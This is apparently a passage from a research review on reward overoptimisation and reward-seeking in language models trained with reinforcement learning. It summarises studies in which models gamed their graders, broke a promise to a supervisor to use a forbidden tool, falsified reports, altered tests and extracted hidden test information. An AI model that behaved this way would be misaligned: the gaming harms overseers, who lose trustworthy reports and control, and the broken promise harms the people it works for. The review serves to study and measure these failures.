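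*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeatedly retraining the reward model in simulations where a "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences. Over-optimization shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimization never disappeared. The most reliable procedure was to restart each round from the original policy instead of continuing from the last one. Restarting discarded any ways of exploiting the reward model that the policy had learned, but it also discarded real progress and limited how far the policy could be optimized.

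These simulations favour the repair in one way, because the gold model is right by definition. If a trick also fools the people who label the new answers, retraining teaches the grader to reward it. This is the problem of a stable model in retraining, where the data fit the model even though a better one exists.

Changing the form of the reward can help more than correcting individual errors. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to look for hidden behaviours in other models. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They then planted behaviours in the other models and gave the investigating model a yes-or-no reward, and it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

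Their third reward came from a judge that compared two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. In half of the training cases, the model under investigation had no planted behaviour, which discouraged false alarms. The trained auditor, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Comparing investigations worked better than scoring them separately in this experiment, but the judge is still a fixed target that an auditor might learn to exploit with longer training.

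### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A policy can exploit a grader without representing it, as when training makes longer answers more common because the grader scores them higher. A *reward-seeking* model instead predicts what the grader rewards and bases its behaviour on that prediction. Both are hard to distinguish from a model that does what its developers intend, because all three behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

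Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader.

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one style of Python code and that users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
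2. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning any preferences.
3. They measured how much more often a copy used a style when its documents said that the grader, and not the users, preferred it.

The documents had to set the grader's preference against the users' because, in earlier trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. As a check, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on all four sets of tasks for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. For the model trained to please users, the result was clear only on the simplest set.

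They then applied the method to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, using a version without safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three parties against each other, the differences changed little during training. This counts against the explanation that later stages were simply better at absorbing documents.

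A second experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

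In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late model therefore kept its promise most reliably when its documents said the leadership wanted the task completed and the grader wanted honesty. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, a safety research organization, had trained on coding tasks where altering the tests earned full reward. The model based on the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned tampering with tests, so the training had affected more than the models' tendency to do that.

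The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions OpenAI never released. They show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not how much of it remains in a released model after safety training. The method also changes the model it measures, and a more capable model might recognize the implanted beliefs and hide its reaction.

There is some evidence that released models exploit the tests that score them. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organization that tests AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. Random guesses submitted to a leaderboard reveal answers in a similar way, but here the model itself carried out the attack. The model cheated, but its behaviour doesn't show whether the cause was a general tendency to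 follow graders or a narrower habit learned on similar tasks.

### Why reward-seeking could spread

A specialized habit is reinforced on only one kind of task, while reward-seeking, or following the grader, can be reinforced on every task. Suppose a habit's weight in the model doubles with every 500 training steps that reinforce it, training lasts 10,000 steps, and reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than each specialized habit. With one kind of task, both habits double 20 times, and reward-seeking stays a thousand times rarer. With ten kinds of task, each specialized habit gets 1,000 steps and doubles only twice, while reward-seeking still doubles 20 times and ends up about 260 times as common as any of them.

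*Physics of RL* studies a toy model of this kind. In it, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at first. This result assumes that what an AI learns about graders on one task carries over to the others. If each kind of task reinforced its own form of reward-seeking, variety would give it no advantage.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a more general framework, *trait selection decomposition*, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. These measurements would let researchers compare and test arguments about why traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues tested the framework on several training pipelines. It could help developers find which part of their training is spreading an unwanted trait, but it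 can't show how common the trait is in a model they haven't measured.

Wanted traits can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward beneficial behaviour. They found improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training hadn't covered, and the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to make models worse. But a reward-seeking model could also do well on such benchmarks if it recognized that it was being graded, so we can't tell from high scores alone which trait has spread.
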